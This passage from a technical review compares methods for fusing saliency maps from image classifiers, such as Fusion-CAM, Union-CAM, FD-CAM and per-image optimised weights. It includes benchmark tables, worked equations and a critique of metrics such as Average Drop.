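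On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the machine with the first remedy had a deletion score of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the mean (lower is better). Its insertion score was slightly worse, at 0.76 compared with 0.79 (higher is better). Integrated Gradients, the best single method on deletion, matched the machine's 0.19, and LIME, the best on insertion, beat it with 0.80.

Borisov and colleagues also added fifteen maps of random noise to five real ones, and the machine's fused maps looked cleaner than the mean. Random noise is the easiest bad map to detect because it resembles no other map. Several maps that highlight the same wrong object would be much harder to reject.

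### A comparison of the rules

Mahlau and Nolde compared ten rules on a ResNet18, using 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 photographs of German traffic signs. They combined maps from seven methods: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM, PolyCAM, RISE and iGOS++, which searches for a mask that changes the prediction. They tuned each rule's settings on ImageNet and reused them on the traffic signs, so the traffic signs are the fairer test.

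| Rule | ImageNet insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet deletion (lower) | Traffic signs insertion (higher) | Traffic signs deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Lower quartile | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Mean divided by the spread | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
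| Boltzmann machine | 0.3827 | 0.0301 | 0.6312 | 0.0744 |

Subtracting half the standard deviation was the best rule overall, but it beat the mean on insertion by only 2.3% on ImageNet and 0.9% on the traffic signs. The Boltzmann machine's settings did not transfer to the traffic signs, and Mahlau and Nolde could not reproduce the large gain on deletion that Borisov and colleagues reported.

On ImageNet, the mean had a better insertion score than any of its seven component maps. Its deletion score was close to the best, but Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and iGOS++ scored better. The mean may do well on insertion partly because it breaks ties. An iGOS++ map assigns exactly zero to many pixels, so the insertion test adds them in random order. Averaging the map with Grad-CAM or RISE puts those pixels in a more useful order, which raises the score even if the iGOS++ map already highlighted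 the most important evidence.

Mahlau and Nolde then built the average one map at a time, starting with the method that scored best and adding the others in order of their scores. The insertion score fell when the fourth, fifth and seventh maps were added. The deletion score was best with only two maps. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean reduced the harm from weak maps, and its advantage over the plain mean grew with the number of maps. They still recommend using all the available maps with this rule, because the losses were small and finding the best subset takes work. This advice is reasonable if nobody has tested the individual maps, but a user who knows that one of them is poor has no reason to include it.

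### How normalisation and averaging interact

*NormEnsembleXAI* (Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek, 2024) found that the choice of normalisation mattered about as much as the choice of rule. The study combined twelve methods, none of them a CAM method, on a ResNet-18 with images from 50 ImageNet classes, and compared three normalisations. Standardisation computes a z-score using one mean and one standard deviation per method across all images. Robust standardisation uses the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). The third only divides by the standard deviation.

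The table shows some of the combinations. Pixel flipping is a removal test similar to deletion. The class test compares the map with one for another class chosen at random, and a low score means that the two maps differ, as they should.

| Normalisation and rule | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Class test (lower) | Pointing game (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardisation, mean | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.79 |
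| Standardisation, maximum | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.67 |
| Standardisation, minimum | 0.058 | 0.631 | 0.64 |
| Division only, mean | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.79 |
| Robust standardisation, mean | 0.061 | 0.344 | 0.70 |
| Average of the single methods | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.72 |

The mean and the maximum score equally well on pixel flipping, but the maximum does far worse on the class test. The maximum keeps whatever any one method highlights, which probably includes regions that look important for every class. If the components are masks between 0 and 1, the maximum also scores better on Average Drop because that metric is biased towards wide maps.

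Robust standardisation did much worse on pixel flipping, even though it should cope best with outliers. This is likely because some maps are close to zero almost everywhere, which makes their interquartile range tiny. Dividing by that range makes their few bright pixels overwhelm the other maps. Robust standardisation also gave the sparsest fused maps, which fits this explanation.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn of two problems with maps that contain negative values. Subtracting the mean or median can turn weak evidence for a class into apparent evidence against it. If one method gives a pixel a strong positive value and another gives it an equally strong negative one, their average is zero, the same as for a pixel that neither method marks as relevant. Most CAMs avoid the second problem because a ReLU removes their negative values, but z-score normalisation reintroduces them.

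For each score in the study, a different single method beat all the fused maps. The authors therefore think the main benefit of averaging is that it gives decent results on every score.

### Resistance to manipulation

Averaging may also make explanations harder to manipulate. Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can alter an image slightly so that the prediction stays the same but the heatmap highlights different regions. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, found that such attacks changed the average of several methods' heatmaps less than they changed the heatmaps from single methods, even when the attacker knew which methods were averaged. They suggest that one alteration rarely misleads different methods in the same way. They tested a hundred images on one network and assumed that the attacker could not change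 the model itself.

Averaging doesn't always increase stability. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combined explanations from three different models, and the result was less robust than the most robust component but more robust than the least. A stable map also isn't necessarily faithful, since a map that was the same for every image would be impossible to manipulate.

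## How are weights set by showing the model a masked image?

An equal average gives a poor map as much influence as a good one. One way to tell them apart is to multiply the image by each component map, so that only the highlighted regions stay visible, and run the model on the result. The map that preserves more of the class score gets the larger fusion weight. The usual formula also subtracts the score that the model gives to a black image:

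β = f(image × map) − f(black image)

Here f is the model's score for the chosen class. Suppose a classifier gives "boat" 0.90 on a full photograph and 0.05 on a black image. The photograph scores 0.55 when masked by the Grad-CAM map and 0.75 when masked by the Score-CAM map. Subtracting the black image's score gives fusion weights of 0.50 and 0.70. Weighting two maps this way takes three extra forward passes, one for each masked photograph and one for the black image. Score-CAM weights single feature maps this way, and the fusion methods below mostly apply the same test to finished maps.

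Unlike equal weights and the Boltzmann machine's weights, these weights contain information about the model. If a map hides the boat and highlights a patch of sky that the model ignores, its masked score falls and it gets less weight for that image.

The weights also favour broad maps. Fake-CAM, the map that hides only one corner, would leave the boat photograph almost intact and get a weight of about 0.85, more than either real map. Brightening a map also tends to raise its weight, even if the ranking of its pixels doesn't change. The test only measures whether the visible part is enough. For the classifier that recognises a dog by its face or its tail, a map of either one alone gets the full weight of 1, although it leaves out half of the evidence.

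### Are gradient maps sharp and masking maps broad?

Most methods of this kind join one gradient-based map to one masking-based map. Dekdegue and colleagues argue that the gradient-based Grad-CAM is precise but noisy and incomplete, while the masking-based Score-CAM covers more of the object but blurs its boundaries. Soomro, Niaz and Choi (2024) also say in *Grad++ScoreCAM* that Grad-CAM often finds only parts of an object.

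Other researchers describe the two families differently. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *UnionCAM*, find that masking removes the background well but can cut away part of the object, so they use the gradient map to fill the object in, whereas Dekdegue and colleagues expect Score-CAM to do this. *Score-CAM* (2020) presents its maps as more concentrated than Grad-CAM's, which is hard to reconcile with "broad but blurred". Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *FD-CAM*, consider gradients better at telling classes apart and masking more faithful when an image contains several targets.

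The way the maps are built gives little reason to expect a difference in sharpness. Both methods use one weight per channel and, at the same layer, add up the same feature maps, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as working at the pixel level. One method's map can be narrower only if that method gives more weight to channels with narrow patterns.

Some evidence supports the version that Li and colleagues prefer. On photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM's highest pixel fell inside the right object's box 81.20% of the time, against 78.46% for Score-CAM and 58.19% for Ablation-CAM. To explain the gap, they use a photograph that VGG16 scores as 97.12% "dog" and 0.68% "cat". Hiding part of the picture can lower the cat's probability by at most 0.68 percentage points, so the weights for "cat" are tiny and hard to tell apart. The same problem affects any fusion weight that comes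 from a masked score.

Whether Grad-CAM or Score-CAM gives the broader map seems to depend on the data and the network. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, *CAPE* (2024) reports an Average Drop of 3.4% for Grad-CAM and 6.5% for Score-CAM, but an ADCC of 56.3 and 78.1 respectively. ADCC penalises maps that cover a lot of the image, so Grad-CAM's map was probably the broader one here. A user therefore can't assume that fusing the two combines sharpness with coverage, although the two families produce different maps and their errors may partly cancel.

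### FD-CAM: two weights for every channel

Eshghi and colleagues see the CAM literature as a series of attempts to fill gaps in earlier methods, and the fusion methods fit that pattern. FD-CAM (2022) combines gradient and score evidence in a single map without masking the image.

For each channel, FD-CAM finds the 5% of channels with the most similar patterns. It runs the network once with this group switched off and once with only this group switched on. The score-based weight is the average of the drop in the class score in the first run and the class score in the second. Li and colleagues use groups because many channels are near-duplicates, so switching off just one may change nothing, as with the dog's face and tail.

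FD-CAM then rescales the gradient-based weights α and the score-based weights s to run from 0 to 1, and combines them:

w = α · exp(s) − 0.5

The two kinds of evidence don't have equal influence in this formula. Since exp(s) is at most 2.72, a channel with α below 0.18 gets a negative weight even if s is 1. That channel's gradient may well be positive, because α only measures where the gradient falls between the lowest and highest gradients. For a channel with α = 0.4, the sign depends on s, with a weight of −0.10 if s is 0 and 0.59 if s is 1.

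Li and colleagues tested the method with VGG16 on 2,000 ImageNet images, using the insertion area minus the deletion area, where higher is better.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.4240 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.4489 |
| FD-CAM without groups, switching off only | 0.4176 |
| FD-CAM with groups, switching off only | 0.4376 |
| FD-CAM without the constant 0.5 | 0.4393 |
| Full FD-CAM | 0.4533 |

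The version in the third row combines roughly the weights of Grad-CAM with those of Ablation-CAM, and it scores below both. The full method beats them, but its lead over Ablation-CAM is small and disappears without the constant, which Li and colleagues set by experiment. They call the formula heuristic and suggest learning a better one. FD-CAM also had the best pointing-game result, 83.70%, although that measures localisation.

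### Increment-CAM: multiplying the maps

Increment-CAM, from 2024, applies Score-CAM to the output of Grad-CAM and multiplies the resulting heatmap by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Dekdegue and colleagues point out that this removes noise that appears in only one map, but also deletes whatever is missing from either map. A pixel with values of 0.9 and 0 ends at 0, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 ends at 0.09, below the 0.25 for a pixel with 0.5 in both maps.

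If one of the dog classifier's maps shows only the face and the other only the tail, multiplying them gives a blank map, even though either patch alone is enough for the full score. A weighted sum of the maps would keep both patches.

Grad++ScoreCAM, by Soomro and colleagues, uses gradient-based maps as masks and weights them by the model's score. To save time, it shrinks the image to the size of the map instead of enlarging the map to the size of the image, as Score-CAM does. With maps from the last layer of VGG-16, the classifier would receive an image of only 14 by 14 pixels. Its class score for such a small image is probably weak evidence of how it treats the original.

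### Union-CAM: a weighted sum, then a choice

Union-CAM, also from 2024, avoids the deletion problem by adding the maps. It first cleans the gradients by setting the lowest 10% in each channel to zero. A ReLU then removes all the negative gradients, so the first step can only affect channels in which more than about 90% of the gradients are positive. Union-CAM multiplies the remaining gradients by the feature maps cell by cell, so its gradient map resembles LayerCAM's more than Grad-CAM's.

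Next, Union-CAM builds a masking-based map in the manner of Score-CAM, gives each map a weight β from its masked score, and adds the two. Hu and colleagues worried that leftover background in the gradient map could spoil the sum, so their method also masks the image with the sum. It returns the sum if that scores higher than the masking-based map, and otherwise returns the masking-based map alone. Suppose the boat photograph scores 0.85 when masked with the sum. The sum then has a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the masking-based map, so Union-CAM keeps the sum.

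Hu and colleagues write that the selection step takes account of spatial consistency as well, but their formula compares only the two masked scores. This makes part of the method's success on Average Drop automatic. If y is the score on the full image and b the score on a black one, the drop for an image is

drop = 100 × max(0, y − b − β) / y

For the boat, the drop is 38.9% for the gradient map (β = 0.50), 16.7% for the masking-based map (β = 0.70) and 5.6% for the sum (β = 0.80). The map with the larger β can never have the larger drop. If the test masks images the same way the method does, Union-CAM can't have a larger drop than its own masking-based map on any image, even if choosing the map by β doesn't improve the explanation.

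On 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG16, Hu and colleagues report an Average Drop of 43.15% for Union-CAM and 56.11% for Score-CAM. Plainly summing the maps and then choosing between maps gave 45.21%, so the cleaning and the weights account for only about two points of the roughly 13-point difference.

### Fusion-CAM in six equations

Dekdegue and colleagues object that Union-CAM, by choosing one whole map, discards valid parts of the map it rejects. Their Fusion-CAM, from March 2026, keeps modified versions of the first two stages and replaces the choice with a pixel-by-pixel rule.

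Equation 1 cleans the finished Grad-CAM map by setting its lowest 10% of pixels to zero. Call the result G, and the Score-CAM map R:

G(p) = Grad-CAM(p) if this is at or above the 10th percentile, and 0 otherwise

Equation 2 computes the weights from masked scores, as in Union-CAM:

β_G = f(image × G) − f(black image)

β_R = f(image × R) − f(black image)

Equation 3 adds the maps:

C(p) = β_G G(p) + β_R R(p)

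Equation 4 masks the image with the combined map C to get its weight β_C, and then weights both C and the Score-CAM map:

L₁(p) = β_C C(p)

L₂(p) = β_R R(p)

Equation 5 measures how similar these two values are at each pixel:

S(p) = 1 − |L₁(p) − L₂(p)|

Equation 6 mixes the larger value with the average, according to that similarity:

F(p) = S(p) · max(L₁(p), L₂(p)) + (1 − S(p)) · (L₁(p) + L₂(p)) / 2

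Take a pixel of the boat photograph where the cleaned Grad-CAM map is 0.9 and the Score-CAM map is 0.4. The weights are 0.5 and 0.7, so the combined value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.73. With β_C = 0.8, L₁ is 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.584, and L₂ is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. They differ by 0.304, so S is 0.696. The larger value is 0.584 and the average is 0.432, which gives

F = 0.696 × 0.584 + 0.304 × 0.432 ≈ 0.538

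The example follows the equations as printed, which include no rescaling between steps, so the sum tends to be brighter than either weighted map. Where G and R are both 1, C is 1.2, and multiplying the photograph by C makes that spot brighter than in the original. Some of the combined map's high weight may come from this extra brightness.

### Does the rule reinforce agreement?

Dekdegue and colleagues say that equation 6 reinforces pixels on which the maps agree and softly blends those on which they conflict. A little algebra shows that it does something else. Let m be the average of L₁ and L₂ and d the difference between them. The larger value is then m + d/2, and S is 1 − d, so

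F = (1 − d)(m + d/2) + d·m = m + d(1 − d)/2

The fused value is the plain mean plus a bonus of d(1 − d)/2. For the pixel above, the bonus is 0.304 × 0.696 / 2 = 0.106, and 0.432 + 0.106 is again 0.538. The table shows the bonus for pairs of values with the same mean.

| L₁ and L₂ | Difference d | Bonus | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.580 |
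| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.580 |
| 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.500 |

A pixel gets no bonus when its values in the two maps are equal, because the maximum of two equal numbers equals their mean. The largest bonus, 0.125, goes to pixels whose two values differ by half of the full range. A pixel with a value of 0.5 in both maps therefore ends up darker than one with values of 0.75 and 0.25.

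The claim is easier to defend if the rule is compared with the maximum. The formula is equivalent to F = max(L₁, L₂) − d²/2, which is the larger value minus a penalty that grows with disagreement. But when the difference is small, the penalty is negligible (0.005 at d = 0.1), so the rule behaves like the maximum, which favours wide maps.

There is also a problem with what counts as agreement. The rule compares the Score-CAM map with a sum that already contains the Score-CAM map. Written in terms of the two original maps, the difference is

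d = |β_C β_G G − (1 − β_C) β_R R|

With the weights from the boat example, d is |0.40 G − 0.14 R|. If Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both give a pixel the maximum value of 1, d is 0.26 and the similarity is only 0.74. If Grad-CAM gives 0.35 and Score-CAM gives 1, d is 0 and the similarity is a perfect 1, even though the two values differ.

The measure also depends on the model's confidence. When a class has a low probability, like the cat at 0.68%, the weights are usually close to zero, so L₁ and L₂ are too. Their difference is then tiny at every pixel, however much the original maps conflict, and the rule takes the maximum.

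A rule that does reward agreement is easy to write. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* combines a gradient map A and a masking map B, both between 0 and 1, as

F = 0.65 A (1 + 0.35 B) + 0.35 B

The product term adds 0.2275 AB to a weighted mean of maps A and B. This term is 0.057 where both maps are 0.5, 0.043 where they are 0.75 and 0.25, and zero where they are 1 and 0. The masking map records how far the model's score for the target region falls when each square of a 14 by 14 grid is covered in turn.

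In tests on image segmentation models, the fused map beat the cell-by-cell gradient map on deletion in all 17 runs. The masking map alone did even better on deletion, but the gradient map was faster and changed less when the image was disturbed. The fused map was a compromise between the two. The deletion test favours the masking map, though, because the test and the map both measure how the score falls when part of the image is removed.

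### What Fusion-CAM's results show

Dekdegue and colleagues tested Fusion-CAM with a ResNet50 on 2,000 natural images from ImageNet and PASCAL VOC 2007, and on 1,000 pictures of plant leaves. These are the ImageNet results, in percent:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Average Increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Insertion minus deletion (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
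| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 30.15 | 61.19 | 18.23 | 42.96 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 32.85 | 64.90 | 21.13 | 43.77 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 32.25 | 65.48 | 17.86 | 47.62 |
| Union-CAM | 16.34 | 38.00 | 65.69 | 21.08 | 44.61 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 42.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 | 47.86 |

The method's clearest improvement is on Average Drop, at 13.25% against 20.13% for Score-CAM. To find the source of the gain, Dekdegue and colleagues added the method's components one at a time. A plain sum of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM scored 17.96%. Cleaning the Grad-CAM map lowered this to 17.10%, weighting by masked scores lowered it to 15.26%, and the pixel rule lowered it to 13.25%.

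Average Drop is a poor test of these steps because it uses the same masked score as the fusion weights. Equation 2 gives more weight to maps that keep the class score high under masking, and Average Drop then measures whether that score stays high under masking. Fusion-CAM's advantage is less automatic than Union-CAM's, since it doesn't pick the map with the best score, but a method should still do well when tested on the quantity that sets its weights. Average Increase has the same problem. Both metrics also give better scores to bright, wide maps, and adding maps and then shifting the result towards the maximum makes a map brighter and wider.

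Insertion minus deletion is the only reported result that doesn't use this masked score, and brightening the whole map wouldn't change it. Fusion-CAM scores 47.86 on this measure and Group-CAM scores 47.62. The 0.24-point lead comes entirely from insertion, which can favour broad maps. On deletion, Fusion-CAM is worse than Group-CAM and even plain Grad-CAM, though better than Score-CAM.

Fusion-CAM did somewhat better on the other datasets. It had the best difference between insertion and deletion on all six, by margins from 0.24 points on ImageNet to 5.20 on PlantVillage, a set of leaf photographs. It had the best deletion area on three. Fusion-CAM seems to have a real but mostly small advantage in ranking pixels. These results don't show that the masked-score weights or the pixel rule produced the advantage, because the step-by-step test covers only Average Drop and Average Increase. Dekdegue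 and colleagues report only those two metrics for VGG16 and MobileNet, where Fusion-CAM again came first.

XGrad-CAM's result in the same comparison also deserves caution. Its Average Drop on ImageNet is 22.53%, 3.79 points below Grad-CAM's, yet the two methods give the same map at the last layer of a ResNet50. Either the maps come from an earlier layer, or the implementations differ in some other way. The gap is larger than the two points that the pixel rule gained.

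Average Drop also varies widely between studies. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report 72.30%, Poppi and colleagues 66.42%, and Dekdegue and colleagues 16.88%. For Score-CAM, the figures are 56.11%, 26.13% and 16.00%. The gap between the two methods is 16 points in the first study, 40 in the second and less than one in the third. Details such as how the software scales the map before masking could produce differences this large, so a figure from one paper should not be used as a benchmark for another.

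### What the fusion costs

On an older graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, Fusion-CAM took an average of 3.478 seconds per image across the six datasets, about 150 times as long as Grad-CAM, which took 0.023 seconds. Union-CAM took 4.562 seconds, although Hu and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for it on a newer card.

Almost all of this time goes into making the Score-CAM map, which took 4.036 of Fusion-CAM's 4.219 seconds on ImageNet. The fusion itself needs only a few extra forward passes, so a user who has already computed both maps can fuse them quickly. One who hasn't could consider Group-CAM, which took 0.498 seconds on ImageNet and came within a quarter of a point of Fusion-CAM on insertion minus deletion.

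A faster masking-based component would remove most of the running time. Byun and Lee (2024), in *ReciproCAM*, perturb the feature map inside the network and report that their method runs 148 times faster than Score-CAM, with a higher ADCC on ResNets and a slightly lower one on VGG-16. At that rate, Score-CAM's four seconds would fall to about 0.03. Dekdegue and colleagues present Fusion-CAM as a framework for any pair of maps, but they varied only the gradient-based component in their tests. Their results suggest that how well a map scores on its own is a poor guide to how well it works in a fusion. Replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ or XGrad-CAM raised the Average Drop on ImageNet to 14.77% and 14.91%, although both had done better than Grad-CAM on their own.

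### Weights for finding objects

*Explain with Confidence* (EWC), a 2025 paper by Somani, Sekh and Prasad from a workshop at the computer vision conference ICCV, has a different purpose. It fuses maps to outline objects when images are labeled only with what they contain. For every image, EWC scores each explanation method on how concentrated its map is, how well the map agrees with the others, and how good an outline it yields from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. These scores set the fusion weights. Two thresholds then turn the fused map into prompts for SAM2, which draws the final outline without further training.

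Rewarding a map for producing a good outline makes sense here because the goal is localisation, but the same weights would be a mistake in an explanation. For the boat classifier that relies on water, EWC would tend to give a low weight to a faithful map, because a map that highlights water gives SAM2 poor prompts for outlining the boat. Somani and colleagues report competitive segmentation on five benchmarks and also describe the fused maps as faithful explanations, but good outlines can't establish that the maps are faithful.

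Somani and Prasad (2025), two of the three researchers, make much the same point in a companion paper, *Rethinking Explainer Trust*. They argue that saliency maps are unreliable cues for segmentation because the maps often differ between methods and highlight incomplete or spurious regions. They credit the segmentation model when the outlines do improve.

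## What is gained by optimising the weights for each image?

Weights from masked scores are set for each component map separately, so they don't account for how well the maps complement one another. Decker and colleagues instead search, for each image, for the weights whose fused map does best on a chosen score. The weights can't be negative, must add up to 1, and are chosen to minimise infidelity, sensitivity to small changes in the image, or both together.

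### Why the search has a definite answer

Infidelity is the mean squared gap between predicted and actual score changes. For a perturbation I, let Δ be the actual change, f(x) − f(x − I). The gap for component map φⱼ is then

gⱼ = I · φⱼ − Δ

The fused map predicts a change of Σ wⱼ (I · φⱼ). Because the weights add up to 1, Δ is the same as Σ wⱼ Δ, so the fused map's gap is the weighted sum of the components' gaps, Σ wⱼ gⱼ. Squaring this sum and taking the mean over the perturbations gives

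infidelity of the fused map = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ Mᵢⱼ, where Mᵢⱼ = mean of gᵢ gⱼ

With seven component maps, M is a 7-by-7 table. Its diagonal holds each map's own infidelity, and the other entries show whether two maps tend to err in the same direction. Filling the table requires running the model on the perturbed images, but the search for weights then uses only the table.

Minimising such an expression under linear constraints is called a quadratic programme, and this one is convex. The infidelity is a mean of squares, so it can't be negative, and plotting it against the weights gives a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. Any blend of two allowed sets of weights is also allowed. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, which standard software finds, though several sets of weights may tie for it.

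Sensitivity leads to the same kind of problem. Decker and colleagues add slight noise to the image, recompute every component map, and measure the mean squared distance between the fused maps before and after. This distance is also the square of a weighted sum. To optimise both scores together, they scale the two tables to the same overall size and add them.

### Two maps, solved by hand

For two maps with weights w and 1 − w, write a and b for their infidelities and c for the mean product of their gaps. The fused map's infidelity is

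w²a + 2w(1 − w)c + (1 − w)²b

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (b − c) / (a + b − 2c)

If this falls outside 0 to 1, the nearer endpoint is best. Mixing helps only if c is smaller than both a and b. Otherwise all the weight goes to the better map.

Take the dog classifier in which the face or the tail adds 0.6 to the score, both together add no more than that, and the collar adds 0.3. One map rates each patch by how far the score falls when it alone is removed, which gives 0 for the face, 0 for the tail and 0.3 for the collar. Another rates each patch by the score it produces when shown alone, which gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose the test makes four removals equally often:

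| Removed | Actual fall | Removal map predicts | Shown-alone map predicts | Best mix predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Tail | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Collar | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Face and tail | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The removal map is wrong only in the last row, by −0.6, so a = 0.36/4 = 0.09. The shown-alone map is wrong by 0.6 in three rows, so b = 0.27. The last row is the only one where both maps are wrong, and their errors there have opposite signs, so c = −0.09. The formula gives w = 0.36/0.54 = 2/3 for the removal map. In the fused map, the face and the tail get 0.2 each and the collar gets 0.3. Its infidelity is 0.03, compared with 0.045 for the equal average and 0.09 for the better single map.

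No map can score below 0.03 on these four removals, because a map gives the face one fixed number, while the face's effect depends on whether the tail is visible. The best weights also depend on which removals the test includes. If it removes only single patches, the removal map is exact and gets all the weight. If every removal is either the collar alone or the face and tail together, the best weights are equal.

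### What the guarantee covers

On the perturbations used to fit the weights, the fused map can't have a higher infidelity than the best component map or the equal average, because the possible weights include a weight of 1 on that component and equal weights on all of them.

New perturbations of the same kind may give a different result. For these, Decker and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

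infidelity with the fitted weights − lowest possible infidelity ≤ C √( 4 ln(16k/δ) / m )

Here k is the number of component maps, m is the number of perturbations used for fitting, and "lowest possible" means lowest over all allowed weights. C is a constant that depends on the sizes of the perturbations and gaps. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many perturbations.

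At the sample size used in the experiments, the bound is too loose to be informative. With seven maps, 50 perturbations and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.79. The proof sets C to at least five times the largest squared gap that any component can have, so the bound is at least 3.9 times that squared gap. The infidelity of a weighted average can never exceed the largest squared gap, so the bound rules nothing out with fewer than 772 perturbations. The support for using 50 therefore comes only from the experiments.

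Even with unlimited perturbations, the guarantee applies only to the chosen score. Shanklin and colleagues proved that scores can conflict, so a fused map with the lowest possible infidelity may do worse than one of its components on another reasonable test.

### Results on ImageNet

For each of 500 random ImageNet images, Decker and colleagues fitted the weights on 50 perturbations and evaluated the fused map on 200 new ones. Each perturbation blurred a random fifth of the image. Three of the seven component methods were CAMs (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), and the other four used pixel-level gradients. The table gives the infidelities, where lower is better. DeiT and SwinT are transformers.

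| Network | Best single method | Equal average | Optimised for infidelity | Optimised for both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 | 2.514 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 | 2.729 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.467 |
| DeiT | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 | 0.339 |
| SwinT | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 | 0.341 |

Unlike the equal average, the map optimised for infidelity beat the best single method on every network, by 7% to 13%. With a ResNet18, the optimised map also beat the best of six gradient-based methods by 6% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Fifty perturbations are evidently enough to find weights that also work on new perturbations.

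It is less clear that the gain comes from mixing the maps. The "best single method" is the one with the lowest infidelity over all the images, whereas the optimiser can give the most weight to a different method for each image. A fairer comparison would use the same 50 perturbations to pick one map per image. Decker and colleagues don't report this, so some of the 7% to 13% gain may come from picking a good map for each image.

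Adding maps did no harm, unlike in Mahlau and Nolde's averages, because the optimiser can give a poor map zero weight. In a test with 100 images on ResNet18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two maps to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with seven, so nearly all the gain came from the third map. Mixing the two types of method helped a little, as infidelity was 2.82 with three gradient-based methods, 2.92 with three perturbation-based ones and 2.76 with all six.

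### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Decker and colleagues kept the weights they had fitted with blurring but changed how the test filled the removed area. With black filling, the optimised map on ResNet18 had an infidelity of 2.82, against 3.14 for the best single method and 3.16 for the equal average. With the image's mean colour, the figures were 2.78, 3.10 and 3.23. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on testing with blurring, but these tests still used infidelity as the score.

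ROAD is a more independent test because it depends only on how the pixels are ranked by importance. The version here removes the most important pixels and records the change in the model's confidence, so a more negative change is better. Decker and colleagues ran it only on ResNet18, with seven gradient-based methods and no CAMs. VarGrad, one of the seven, measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image.

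| Map | Top 10% removed | Mean over removals of 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| VarGrad | −2.37 | −9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −3.09 | −9.77 |
| Equal average | −2.21 | −9.57 |
| Optimised for infidelity | −2.66 | −9.50 |
| Optimised for both scores | −3.30 | −10.25 |
| Optimised for sensitivity | −3.36 | −10.37 |

Optimising the weights for infidelity improved on the equal average only for removals of up to 40%, and was slightly worse over the whole range. The weights optimised only for the map's stability, and not for faithfulness, gave the best ROAD result.

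The component methods may explain this odd result. Guided Backpropagation and VarGrad were the two least sensitive single methods on this network and had the two best ROAD scores, so optimising the weights for stability probably favours them. But Guided Backpropagation failed the weight randomisation test, so a good ROAD score for a fused map that relies on it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### What the weights mean

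When Decker and colleagues optimised both scores, the weight of nearly every method varied from almost 0 to almost 1 between images, and the methods given the most weight differed between networks. They take this as evidence that no single method can explain every prediction.

The weights can vary widely even when the choice between maps hardly matters. In the two-map formula, the denominator a + b − 2c is the mean squared difference between the two maps' predictions. When the maps are nearly identical, it is close to zero, so small errors in a and b determine the weights. If c = 1.00, for example, the first map gets a weight of 1 when a = 1.00 and b = 1.02, but a weight of 0 when a = 1.02 and b = 1.00. The fused map looks almost the same in both cases. A weight of 0 for Grad-CAM on one image is therefore not evidence that Grad-CAM failed there, particularly if Grad-CAM++ is also one of the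 combined maps.

In one experiment, the weights did vary with the size of the object. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME that differed in how they divided the image and in how strongly they limited the number of highlighted patches. The versions with the strictest limit got significantly more weight on images where the object filled less than 20% of the frame than on images where it filled more than 60%. Optimising the weights is useful here because nobody has to fix the limit in advance.

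### Optimising for stability or simplicity

A fused map that hardly changes when the image does is easier to trust, but optimising for stability alone is risky. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, point out that the least sensitive explanation is a constant that explains nothing. Fake-CAM is the same for every image, so its sensitivity is zero, and minimising sensitivity would give it all the weight if it were one of the components.

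Optimising for stability (low sensitivity) also takes longer than optimising for infidelity. Testing infidelity takes one run of the model per perturbation, and the results can be reused for every component map. Testing sensitivity means redrawing every component map for every noisy copy, or 350 maps for seven methods and 50 copies. On an Nvidia RTX A5000, optimising the weights for infidelity took 0.75 to 1.49 seconds per image, depending on the network. Optimising them for sensitivity took 7.5 to 37 seconds, even though no component was as slow as Score-CAM. Adding a Score-CAM map that takes four seconds to draw would add more than three minutes for 50 copies.

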